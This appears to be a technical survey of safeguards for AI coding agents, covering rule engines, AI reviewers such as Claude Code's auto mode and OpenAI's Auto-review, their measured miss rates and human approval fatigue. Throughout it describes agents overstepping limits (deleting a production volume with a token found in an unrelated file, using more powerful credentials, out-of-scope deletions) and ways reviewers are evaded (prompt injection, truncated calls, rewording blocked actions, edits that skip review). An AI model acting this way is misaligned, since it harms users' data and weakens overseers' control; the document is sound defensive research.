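- The evidence is current and supports the decision.
- The advice addresses the actual hazard.
- The action is within the system's authority and follows procedure, including any requirements on reversibility.
- The predicted physical consequences are acceptable.

ADMITBench scores only actions that pass all five of its gates, using a weighted score to rank them by quality and usefulness. Under the weights alone, an action that got nothing for admissibility (the gate on authority and procedure) and full marks elsewhere would score 0.80 out of 1, but ADMITBench excludes it. Misra and colleagues report no results for any model, so their case for this design rests on argument.

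The cost formula is itself a kind of score, since a small enough p can offset any loss. Hard conditions suit losses that a company can't accept even once and actions that the agent has no authority to take. But a rule that stops every deletion in production will also stop the removal of expired temporary files, and reviewers will soon learn to approve requests without reading them. A sensible arrangement is to keep the hard conditions few, apply them first, and use the formula to decide how closely to check everything else.

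### Sorting real outputs

"Ask" suits an action when a person can supply the missing fact, such as which job belongs to the user. "Deny" suits an action that breaks a hard condition or has an obvious safer alternative. For example, Anthropic's reviewer should never approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside service. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

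Ghanem would require a person to approve generated patches that affect logins, encryption or access rights. A command that someone runs on AI advice should have to meet the same conditions as one an agent runs.

The table applies these criteria to routine actions that Anthropic's default rules allow, to incidents from Anthropic's own records, and to the PocketOS deletion.

| Output | Deciding attributes | Result |
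|---|---|---|
| Search and read a project's source files | Changes nothing and sends nothing outside | Allow |
| Edit a source file in the project folder | Version control can restore it | Allow |
| Install a package already on the project's list | Someone has already chosen the package | Allow |
| Delete matching branches on the shared server after "clean up old branches" | Hard to undo, and the user may have meant only local branches | Ask |
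| Cancel the job with the most similar name after "cancel my job" | The agent guessed the target, which may be someone else's | Ask |
| Run a migration on a production database | Changes live data that customers depend on | Ask |
| Kill processes across about two thousand pods | Very large blast radius, including other jobs | Ask |
| Post an internal report on a public site after an internal upload failed | Nobody can reliably undo a leak | Deny |
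| Grant full administrative control when the user asked for read-only billing access | Exceeds the request, and a narrower role would do | Deny |
| Rerun a failed deployment with a flag that skips the check | Removes a safeguard on shared systems | Deny |
| Delete a storage volume using a token found in an unrelated file | No request, no authority, an unverified target and no dependable backup | Deny |

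## Rule engines that allow, hold or block a proposed action

Once a company has decided which outputs to allow, hold or block, a rule engine can apply those decisions to every tool call. The engine takes milliseconds and returns the same result for the same facts. It makes wrong decisions when it receives wrong facts or when its rules omit a relevant condition.

### One evaluation, step by step

Suppose the engineer has again asked an agent to "clean up the old database copies", and the agent proposes `db delete shop_replica`, where `db` stands for the company's database tool. One evaluation runs like this:

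1. The harness intercepts the call and passes it to the engine before running anything.
2. The engine parses the call into a tool (the shell), an action (delete) and a target (`shop_replica`).
3. It adds context that the command doesn't contain. The company's inventory lists the replica as a production system, the backup service has no copy of it, and the session log shows what the agent has done so far.
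4. It tests each rule's condition against these facts and collects the rules that match.
5. If the matching rules disagree, it takes the strictest result. Deny beats ask, and ask beats allow.
6. If no rule matches, it applies a default.
7. It returns the result with a reason and writes both to a log.

The context in step 3 should come from the company's own records, not from the agent. PocketOS's agent guessed that its deletion would affect only staging, and an engine that relied on that guess would have applied the staging rules.

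### Six rules and three commands

A company could cover the engineer's request with these rules:

```
1  DENY   if the credential is not on this task's list
2  DENY   if action = delete and environment = production
          and no backup exists outside the agent's reach
3  ASK    if action = delete and the request does not name the target
4  ASK    if action = write or delete, and environment = production
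5  ALLOW  if action = read and the target holds no secrets
6  ALLOW  if action = delete and the target's name starts with "shop_copy_"
   DEFAULT: ASK
```

Assume that the agent uses its proper credential and that the inventory lists `shop_copy_2023` as a test system.

| Proposed command | Matching rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `db list` | 5 (allow) | Allow |
| `db delete shop_copy_2023` | 3 (ask), 6 (allow) | Ask |
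| `db list && db delete shop_replica` | First part: 5 (allow). Second part: 2 (deny), 3 and 4 (ask) | Deny |

The second command gets an "ask" because the engineer never named a database. Rule 6 avoids a question only when the request names the copy.

The third line chains two commands, and the shell runs the second if the first succeeds. The engine has to split the chain, evaluate each part and apply the strictest result to the whole line. A rule that only checked whether the line started with `db list` would have allowed the deletion.

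The agent can act on the reason returned with the denial. If it learns that the replica has no independent backup, it can make one and propose the deletion again. Rule 2 then no longer matches, and rules 3 and 4 send the proposal to the engineer, who may know whether the replica is a leftover.

### When rules disagree

Taking the strictest result is one way to settle conflicts. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a harness that relies mostly on order. They write the decision as a function:

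D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, prompt or deny

"Prompt" here means "ask". Each rule sets conditions on the tool's name, the arguments and the state of the session, and specifies a result. It matches only if all three conditions hold.

Agentao first refuses any action on a built-in list of unsafe actions, any that changes data while the session is read-only, and any that matches a deny rule for the current run. It then checks the company's own rules from top to bottom and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it checks the rules attached to the session's mode in the same way. If none of those matches either, Agentao asks for confirmation when the tool's description calls for it and otherwise allows the call.

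First-match order makes exceptions easy to write, but a careless edit can reverse a decision. If an administrator moved rule 6 above rule 3, Agentao would delete `shop_copy_2023` without asking. Agentao's default is also more permissive than the example's. Agentao rejects unknown tools and malformed calls, but a known tool runs if no rule covers it and nobody marked it as needing confirmation. Jin and colleagues present a design and don't claim a formal guarantee of safety.

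### Fixed lists and conditional rules

The simplest rule set is a fixed list of tools or commands to allow, hold or block. GitLab, for example, sorts tools into read, write and delete. Anyone can read such a list and predict what it will do, but it doesn't take the task into account. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent with a payment tool. A list that permits payments lets an attacker steal money while the agent summarizes an inbox, but one that forbids them prevents the agent from making a refund the user asked for.

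*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for rules that test more than a tool's name. Each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient isn't a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the agent, run a predefined action, or make the model reconsider. AgentSpec tests its rules before an action, after the result comes back, and when the agent finishes.

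Its designers tested it on 750 risky instructions for a coding agent, 30 in each of 25 categories. The agent wrote code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs, or 79%. Wang and colleagues report a rate above 90%, which is correct if one excludes 58 programs that lacked the bug the instruction asked for. Most of the remaining misses were in one category, side-channel flaws (information leaks through signals such as timing), where the rules caught 3 of 25. After inspection, the researchers judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless.

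They wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so the result applies only to harms that a rule's author already has in mind. Having a model write the rules didn't remove this limit. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, wrote rules from a tenth of the examples, and these caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some failures came from rules that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Testing the conditions added little delay, taking about 3 milliseconds in agent runs that averaged 25 seconds.

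### Rules that depend on earlier steps

A rule can also depend on what the agent has already done. For the database request, a company might allow a deletion only after the agent has checked the database for open connections and found none. The deletion command is the same whether or not the agent checked, so the rule engine needs the session's history to tell the difference.

In Sapien, a model drafts rules of this kind for each task. Before the agent starts, the model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy, which ordinary code then enforces. For "refund the person who sent me money last week", the policy requires the agent to list the transactions first. It then permits a payment only if the recipient is a sender in the list and the amount also appears there. The drafting model normally reads no emails, files or web pages, so instructions an attacker plants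 there can't change the policy. The exception is when a request points to another document, such as a to-do list, and the model drafts the rest of the policy after the agent has fetched that document.

Tiffany and colleagues compared Sapien with a simpler policy, in which a model lists the tools each task may use. They assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether each policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The table gives the share of attacks that each policy ruled out. AgentDojo's tasks are short, and its figures are ranges across four models. Toolathlon's tasks are long and spread over 32 applications, and its figures come from one model.

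| Benchmark | Attacks | List of tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon | 212 | 32% | 65% |

The difference is larger on Toolathlon because its attacks misuse tools that the task needs. Not all of the other 35% of attacks would succeed in practice, since a real agent often ignores planted instructions.

On Toolathlon, Sapien's success rate was within 4% of an unrestricted agent's, and the agent found a permitted alternative within one retry for 84% of blocked actions. However, the average task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

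Most of the attacks that remained possible put harmful content into a permitted call. In one task, the agent compiles interview feedback into a file, and the attacker wants a rejection changed to a "strong hire". The agent needs to write that file anyway, so a rule about which files it may write doesn't stop the attack.

The researchers switched off a tool that could run any Python program and made Sapien's policies restrict which shell commands the agent could use. They explain that the effect of a payment call is clear from its arguments, while the effect of an arbitrary program is much harder to work out. Coding agents depend heavily on such general tools, so Sapien would probably do less well with them. A vague request also produces a loose policy. If an inbox contains messages from two people called Bob, "reply to Bob" permits a reply to either. A policy drafted from "clean up the old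 database copies" could likewise permit the deletion of the replica.

### Checking the rules for gaps before use

A long rule set can contain gaps and contradictions that nobody notices by reading it. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a logical formula, to find them before the rules go into service. ActGov first reduces each call to a record with a fixed set of fields, such as whether the task permits the tool and where an argument came from. Each field has a limited number of possible values, so the solver can cover every combination. For each safety requirement, it looks for a record r and a decision v such that

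r is a valid record, the rules give v for r, and v violates the requirement.

If the solver finds such a pair, the rules have a gap or a conflict and go back for revision. If no such pair exists for any of the requirements, the rules meet them all.

One requirement is that the engine must never allow a deletion in production without a backup. The six rules meet it when the strictest result wins. If the first matching rule decided the result and rule 6 were at the top, the solver would find a counterexample: a production database that has no backup and whose name starts with "shop_copy_".

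The guarantee covers only written requirements. It also depends on correct records, and a language model fills in some of their fields at run time, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets that field wrong, a correct rule can give the wrong result.

Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 propose rules over ten rounds, with people reviewing them, and then tested the rules on attacks not used in that process. On AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded in 3% to 7% of runs without a defense and in none with ActGov. On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, they succeeded in 4% to 11% of runs without a defense and in less than 1% with ActGov. With ActGov, the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 4 to 14 percentage points on AgentDojo and by up to 17 on AgentDyn, depending on the model.

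The rules worked poorly outside the benchmark they were developed for. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the agent, 77% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks succeeded without a defense and 60% with rules developed for AgentDyn. With rules developed for AgentDojo, only 10% succeeded. No attack succeeded with those rules either, but operators are likely to turn off an engine that blocks most useful work. A company that adopts a ready-made rule set will probably need to adapt it to its own tools.

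### Leaving no other route to the target

Both Sapien and ActGov assume that every action passes through their checks. A company using either one has to ensure this, and how hard that is depends on where the engine is placed.

A hook in the harness runs just before a tool call. It has access to the user's request and the session's history, which rules like number 3 need. But the only part of the action it receives is the call itself. If the agent runs a script that sends twenty requests to a cloud provider, the hook receives the command to run the script, but not the twenty requests.

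A gateway is a server between the agent and the systems it works on. It receives all twenty requests, whichever program sent them, but usually has less information about what the user wanted. The gateway is effective only if the agent's machine can't reach those systems any other way.

Limits on credentials make the target system itself reject a forbidden request. They apply however the request reaches the system, but they are usually coarse. A credential may allow deletions in staging and forbid them in production, but its limits can't depend on how a request is worded.

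PocketOS had none of these checks in the right place when its agent sent a request directly to Railway. A hook that covered only a tool called "delete volume" would not have checked that request. A gateway would have received it if the agent had been unable to connect to Railway directly. A company can also keep its powerful credentials on the gateway, so that requests that bypass it lack a valid token.

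In *ElephantBroker*, Lupascu and Lupascu (2026) describe their own company's product, which intercepts calls at a hook in the agent, at a proxy (a kind of gateway) and in the software library used to build the agent. They distinguish interception from an advisory verdict, where the agent is told that a call is unsafe but can still make it.

A check that runs before an action can still be only advisory. *Think Before You Act* (2026) presents JevAct, which tests calls that change records, using code for facts in the tool results and a model for questions about the conversation. JevAct sends a flagged call back for revision at most twice, then lets the next proposal run unchecked so that the agent can't get stuck. This may be a reasonable way to reduce ordinary mistakes, but it won't stop an agent that keeps proposing the same deletion.

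### A gate compared with a rules file

Many teams put their rules in a text file that the agent reads at the start of a session. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word file of this kind alongside an enforced gate. The agents were Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode (with a DeepSeek model), and they worked on small programming projects with the vendors' permission prompts switched off.

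All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced situations that could lead them to break a rule. In one, the official route to some data rejected the request, but a route marked "do not use" would have worked. In another, the agent's own token had expired, and a nearby file contained a more powerful one. A third contained a planted instruction to send the agent's token elsewhere. The gate was a filter in front of a mock service, and it used a fixed table of forbidden requests and no model. Over the network, the agents could reach only that service and the model vendor.

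Agents behind the gate sent forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, 3 without the rules file and 2 with it. The gate blocked all 11 requests. In 45 other runs, the agents had no gate and were given a neutral text file instead. Forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of those runs, and the service refused them in 3. OpenCode was the agent in all 5 of the runs with forbidden requests behind the gate and in 6 of the 7 without it.

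These figures don't settle whether the file made agents behave better. Because of a mistake in the script, every run in these three situations with the rules file took place behind the gate, as did every run with no file, so it is unknown how many forbidden actions agents would have completed with only the file to restrain them. The difference between 3 and 2 is also far too small to interpret. The one hint that the file had some effect is that OpenCode used the more powerful token in all 5 runs without the file, but tried to use it in only 1 of the 5 runs with the file, and the gate blocked that attempt.

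The ordinary programming tasks gave clearer evidence that agents can interpret the same sentence differently. One line in the file required a unique key on any request that a client might repeat, such as a payment. Another told the agent to build exactly what the task asked for. Codex added the key even where the task didn't mention it, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0% to 67.7%. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. The hidden tests followed Dhuri's own reading of the line, so Codex's reading wasn't unreasonable, but a control shouldn't depend on how an agent interprets it.

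The gate's task was easier than most real ones because the experiment's designer could list every forbidden request in advance. The study also shows that credentials can easily get past such a gate. The test setup accidentally left access keys for four model vendors where every agent could read them, and one run printed all four, though no run used another vendor's key.

### Where rules break

People often write allow rules that are far too broad. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code in June 2026 had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed whole interpreters such as Python, which run whatever code they receive. If all these shares refer to active users, as the wording suggests, nearly everyone who wrote an allow rule wrote one that permits almost anything. If a rule allowing Python were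 added to the six rules above, `python cleanup.py` could run without a request for approval, even if the script deleted the replica.

The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Claude Code's auto mode suspends such rules so that its AI reviewer still receives the call, but they apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

Rules also become outdated. Rule 6 was safe when every database whose name began with "shop_copy_" was a leftover, but it becomes dangerous when somebody creates a live database with that prefix and the inventory doesn't yet list it as production. Allow rules need an expiry date because an outdated one can go unnoticed until it lets the wrong action through, whereas people soon complain about an outdated deny rule that blocks their work.

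Rules that match text also miss risky commands written in ways the rule's author didn't anticipate, since a shell accepts many forms of the same command. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by converting each command to a standard form and parsing it. It then scores the command on its structure, the kind of action, the files it touches, and its resemblance to 139 known risky patterns. Reading a system file gets a low score and writing to it a high one, while any access to stored secrets counts as risky.

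A weighted sum of the four scores decides the result:

- Below a lower threshold, CARE allows the command.
- Above an upper threshold, it denies the command.
- In between, it denies the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough alone, and otherwise passes it to a language model, which has instructions to deny when in doubt.

If CARE can't parse a command that contains high-risk terms, it denies it.

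In a test on 549 commands, CARE caught 75.9% of the dangerous ones and blocked 0.9% of the safe ones, while a list of 22 text patterns caught 17.3% of the dangerous ones. Most of the gain came from assessing what a command does and where. CARE caught only 42.3% without the score for the kind of action and 52.7% without the score for files. The language model handled 23 of the 549 commands, correcting three false blocks but catching no additional dangerous commands.

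CARE still missed about a quarter of the dangerous commands. It examines each command without the user's request or the earlier steps, so it can't tell whether the user wanted a particular deletion. Some harm also doesn't appear in the command's text, as when a command sets something up to run at the next build or startup. The AI reviewer in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) is instructed to consider this possibility separately. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) tested AgentSpec with default rules covering file deletion, outgoing data and access to system files. The failures it studied included agents that rewrote their own goals or did extra work nobody had asked for. An agent can drift from its task in either way without triggering any of those rules.

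## AI reviewers that decide in place of a person

It is hard to write a rule in advance that determines whether a user meant to permit a particular deletion. An AI reviewer tries to judge each case by reading the user's messages alongside the proposed action. The two reviewers with the most published data are Claude Code's auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on a single plan, according to its *Auto mode for Claude Code*, and OpenAI added Auto-review to Codex in April.

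### Which actions reach Claude Code's reviewer

Most tool calls in auto mode skip the reviewer. In March, Anthropic described three tiers:

- Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run at once. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules.
- Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once.
- Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and edits elsewhere on the machine.

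The current manual page, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, adds that Claude Code applies deny and ask rules first, so the reviewer can't approve anything those rules cover. Edits to certain protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, go to the reviewer even when the files are in the project folder.

The reviewer ran on Sonnet 4.6 in March and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default, whichever model the agent uses. Its prompt explains how to work out what an action would really do and what the user has authorized. A company can specify in plain English which systems it trusts, what else to block and which exceptions to make. Until the company specifies which systems it trusts, the reviewer treats the company's own cloud storage as an outside destination.

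Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* ranks the rules inside this prompt. Hard blocks allow no exceptions. Soft blocks can be overridden by a listed exception or by a user message that describes the exact action. For example, "force-push this branch" permits a force push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. Because a model interprets all of these rules, even a hard block is less certain to work than a deny rule in the harness.

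The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban. However, Claude Code condenses the conversation when a session gets too long, which can remove the instruction. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to last.

### A fast filter and a slower check

The reviewer first works as a filter. It is instructed to lean toward blocking and answers yes or no in a single token (a word or part of one). If the filter passes the action, the action runs. If the filter flags it, the model reads the same material again with an instruction to reason before deciding.

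The slower check can release an action that the filter flagged but can't catch one that the filter let through. In Anthropic's March figures, adding the slower check cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% but raised misses from 6.6% to 17%. It therefore released about 95% of the harmless actions the filter had flagged and about 11% of the harmful ones. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company, misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 6.6% is probably an average over repeated runs, since 6.6% of 52 actions is 3.4, which isn't a whole number.

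If 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful, these rates give approximately:

| | Filter alone | Filter and slower check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions stopped | 9 | 8 |
| Harmful actions let through | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless actions stopped | 849 | 40 |

With the filter alone, about one in 92 stopped actions would be harmful, compared with about one in six with both stages. Adding the slower check would avoid about 800 false alarms but let roughly one more harmful action through.

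A false alarm usually leads only to a retry, but Claude Code returns to asking the user after twenty blocks in a session. With the filter alone, false alarms would reach that limit after about 235 harmless calls, and long sessions would soon return to the constant prompts that auto mode was meant to replace. With the slower check added, reaching the limit would take about 5,000 harmless calls.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a pull request) as permission for a force push. In other cases, it took the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt to correct this but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

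### What the reviewer doesn't get to read

In the March design, the reviewer received the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, for instance by claiming that the user had implicitly agreed. It removed tool results because prompt injections arrive in them. If a planted line in a file leads the agent to send passwords to an unknown address, the reviewer doesn't see the line but can still reject the action. A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and attaches a warning to suspicious ones.

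When Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs, the reviewer got worse at catching overeager actions if it also saw the agent's explanations and the tool results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. The reviewer now also reads CLAUDE.md, the project's file of standing instructions.

A reviewer that can't see tool results has more trouble identifying an action's targets. If the agent cancels job abc123, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent took that ID from a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Yang and colleagues measured the effect with a common checking procedure run on nine models. When the request stated the permitted scope, the reviewer missed 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations without tool results and 4% with them. When the request didn't state the scope, adding the results didn't help, and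 the overall miss rate went from 58% to 62%.

Anthropic has since closed some of these gaps individually. By default, the reviewer now blocks a forced deletion of a whole folder if the command names the folder only through a variable whose value the reviewer can't determine. The agent can then retry the command with the full path.

A similar problem arises when an agent delegates part of its task to a subagent. The subagent's "user messages" come from the first agent, so anything that agent asks for would look as if a person had authorized it. Claude Code therefore has the reviewer check the assignment before the subagent starts, each action while it works, and the whole history when it finishes.

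### After a denial

In March, a blocked agent received the reviewer's reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach instead of working around the block. According to Anthropic's manual, the reason in most sessions is now the fixed text "Blocked by classifier". This gives the agent less help in finding a safe alternative, but may also make it harder for the agent to reword a bad action until it passes.

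After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user about the next action, and auto mode resumes if the user approves it. In March, Claude Code ended unattended runs at this point because there was no user to ask. Now it refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Fewer overnight jobs will fail this way, but an agent that keeps trying for the same outcome has more chances to get past a reviewer that sometimes misses actions it should block.

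### OpenAI's reviewer at the sandbox boundary

Auto-review depends on Codex's sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles only actions that would otherwise need a person's approval, such as a command that needs blocked network access or an edit outside the permitted folders. With network access blocked, a command to delete a cloud database would go to the reviewer, but a command to delete a file in the project folder would not.

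*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and ran without review. The other 720 would have interrupted people under manual approval, but went to the AI reviewer instead, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask. The snapshot only counts decisions, so it doesn't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

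OpenAI relied mainly on synthetic cases to test whether the reviewer blocks unsafe actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, including unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. That figure falls to 90.2% when the test also includes destructive deletions and data tampering, although Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of real requests that users had approved. It therefore rarely blocks actions that users would allow, but people approve nearly everything, so their approval is poor evidence that an action was safe.

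OpenAI's reviewer is a Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's, it reads tool results and the agent's visible updates, and it can run read-only checks. It doesn't receive the agent's hidden reasoning. Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or ten within the last fifty reviews. A user can overrule a denial for one exact action, but the reviewer checks the retry and can still deny it.

Reading tool results could expose OpenAI's reviewer to planted instructions. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the underlying models. With no reviewer, attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against Claude and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review thus prevented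 about two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while Claude's reviewer had very few to prevent. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

### When the request is ambiguous

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom later built UnderSpecBench, ran the first independent test of auto mode in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They used AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 prompts about canceling jobs, restarting services, and cleaning up branches and artifacts (files left over from builds and experiments). The user's goal is always clear, but the prompt may not specify the target, the blast radius or the level of risk. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and 81.0% of the out-of-scope ones went through.

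Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the reviewer. Misses were most common in artifact cleanup, at 92.9%. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents edited the files that recorded the system's state. A shell command with the same effect would have gone to the reviewer, but these edits didn't. Many companies keep the real state in a remote service that such an edit wouldn't reach, so the benchmark may exaggerate this gap. The gap matters more where files in the project control live infrastructure.

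The edits explain only a small part of the result. Among the 160 actions the reviewer judged, it blocked 29.7% of the harmful ones and 31.9% of the harmless ones, which is no better than blocking at random.

This is far worse than Anthropic's 17%, but the tests define harm differently. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterward, so each was conspicuous enough for a person to notice. AmPermBench counts an action as harmful if it touches anything outside the answer key's list of permitted targets, even when the prompt doesn't make the limit clear. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to the different workload and don't consider the two results contradictory. In both sets of misses, the reviewer struggles to judge how far a user's consent extends.

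Yang and colleagues also used AmPermBench for the operations tasks they ran on newer products in November. Claude Code's reviewer did best, missing just over half of the out-of-scope actions, while the one in Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 28 of 35 and Codex's missed 78 of 84. A stronger reviewer model didn't reliably help. When the researchers replayed Codex's 84 actions, the usual reviewer model missed 77 and a stronger one missed 82. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because that model refused to answer at the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. The same model change raised false blocks from 23 to 134 on 224 harmless actions from another benchmark.

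Trębacz and colleagues had found that stronger models were better at recognizing risk and user intent. The two findings are compatible if a stronger model judges danger better but still can't apply an ownership rule it was never given.

Codex's reviewer also made a different kind of mistake by approving some actions that it recognized had little authorization. After Yang and colleagues added the permitted scope to the requests, it placed 76 of the 84 actions in this category. Of these, it blocked all 46 that it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 that it rated medium-risk, usually noting that the effect was small or reversible. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, which describes a reviewer that can approve an action either because the risk is low or because the user has authorized it sufficiently. Under such a policy, the reviewer may let the agent delete a colleague's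 file against the user's stated limits because one file seems unimportant. A company that wants those limits enforced has to require sufficient authorization regardless of risk.

### Hardening and the move to default

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by adding the checks on repository visibility and unsaved work, along with rules for handling sensitive data.

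Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never received. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement on unseen attacks is good evidence that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. But the announcement doesn't include a new false-block rate, so it is unclear whether the stricter reviewer blocks more legitimate actions. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, had at least one denial in about 10% of its sessions.

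The new default took effect on August 14, 2026, for the Pro, Max and Team plans. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

Anthropic justified the change by comparing the reviewer with ordinary users, including in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. It also used a model to grade sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work. The sample excludes any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

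The programmer Simon Willison (2026), on *Simon Willison's Weblog*, agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every few steps, but wants more independent confirmation. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a particular tool before running the tests. The tool is malicious and steals data, but the command looks like normal setup, so a reviewer that reads only the command has little reason to object. *Shall We Approve?* found that, even without an attacker, auto mode allowed commands that the user had asked for but that also had hidden harmful effects.

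Anthropic warns in its manual that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI calls Auto-review "not a deterministic security guarantee". Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes production changes themselves. A company can enforce this by writing ask rules for the relevant commands, so that a person has to approve a production deployment while the reviewer handles the rest of the session.

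### A model for the facts and fixed rules for the decision

Another design uses a model to answer factual questions about an action and leaves the decision to fixed rules. Beno (2026) tested this design in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* for Agent Approve, which sells such a system. Each rule combines a description, such as "permanently deletes data", with a result of allow, ask or block. The model receives the proposed tool call and all the descriptions, and returns a probability for each. Ordinary code treats any probability of at least 0.5 as a match and works out the result.

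If the agent proposes to delete `shop_replica`, the model might return 0.98 for "permanently deletes data" and 0.90 for "changes production state". The first rule blocks the action by default, and the second requires human approval. If the code applies the strictest result, it blocks the deletion. The model doesn't have to judge whether the request to "clean up the old database copies" covers the replica, which is the kind of question auto mode's reviewer often gets wrong.

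Beno tested 22 "decision models", which return probabilities without writing any text, and two general-purpose models. The final test used 1,108 synthetic tool calls and 23 rules for when to block a call or ask for approval. It compared giving the models only a one-sentence definition of each rule with also giving them examples of what the rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, Jev 1.14, the model Agent Approve chose, detected 98.2% of rule violations, up from 89.3%, and the share of harmless actions that triggered a rule fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. On scenarios written later, detection rose from 84.6% to 95.6%.

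The many interruptions with the short definitions came from small errors that added up across rules. Jev wrongly matched a rule in only about 2.5% of individual judgments, but with 23 rules to check, nearly a third of harmless actions triggered at least one rule. A company should therefore measure false alarms per action, since the rate per rule greatly understates how often a long rule set raises them.

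Examples improved detection for all 23 models in this comparison and reduced errors per rule for 21 of them. The examples seem to work by showing where each rule's boundary lies. Strong models kept nearly all the improvement when the examples described operations without naming specific commands. But the correct answers followed the same detailed boundaries, so some of the "violations" that models missed with short definitions may reflect reasonable readings of a vague rule. Other models wrote and labeled the test cases, and the interruption rate comes from only 252 harmless actions.

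The model also has to receive the whole action. When Beno kept only the first part of tool calls longer than 16 kilobytes, ten models that had caught every violation in the full calls caught only 65.2% of them. An attacker could presumably exploit this by putting the harmful part of a script at the end, so an engine should hold any call that is too long for its model to read in full.

Jev had a median response time of 120 milliseconds and cost $0.46 per thousand calls, which is cheap enough to check every action. But the model in these tests didn't receive the user's request, so if an engineer explicitly orders the deletion of `shop_copy_2023`, the rule against permanent deletion still blocks it unless the company has written an exception.

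## What people catch when asked to approve, and how to ask them

When a rule returns "ask", the check depends on how well the person answering judges the command. Anthropic tested this before making auto mode the default. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

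Of the 1,053 commands, the testers refused 143 (13.6%) and Claude Code's AI reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed about the same.

Approval fatigue, the loss of attention in people who are asked too often, probably explains much of that decline, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue doesn't explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands.

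### Adding a person behind the AI reviewer

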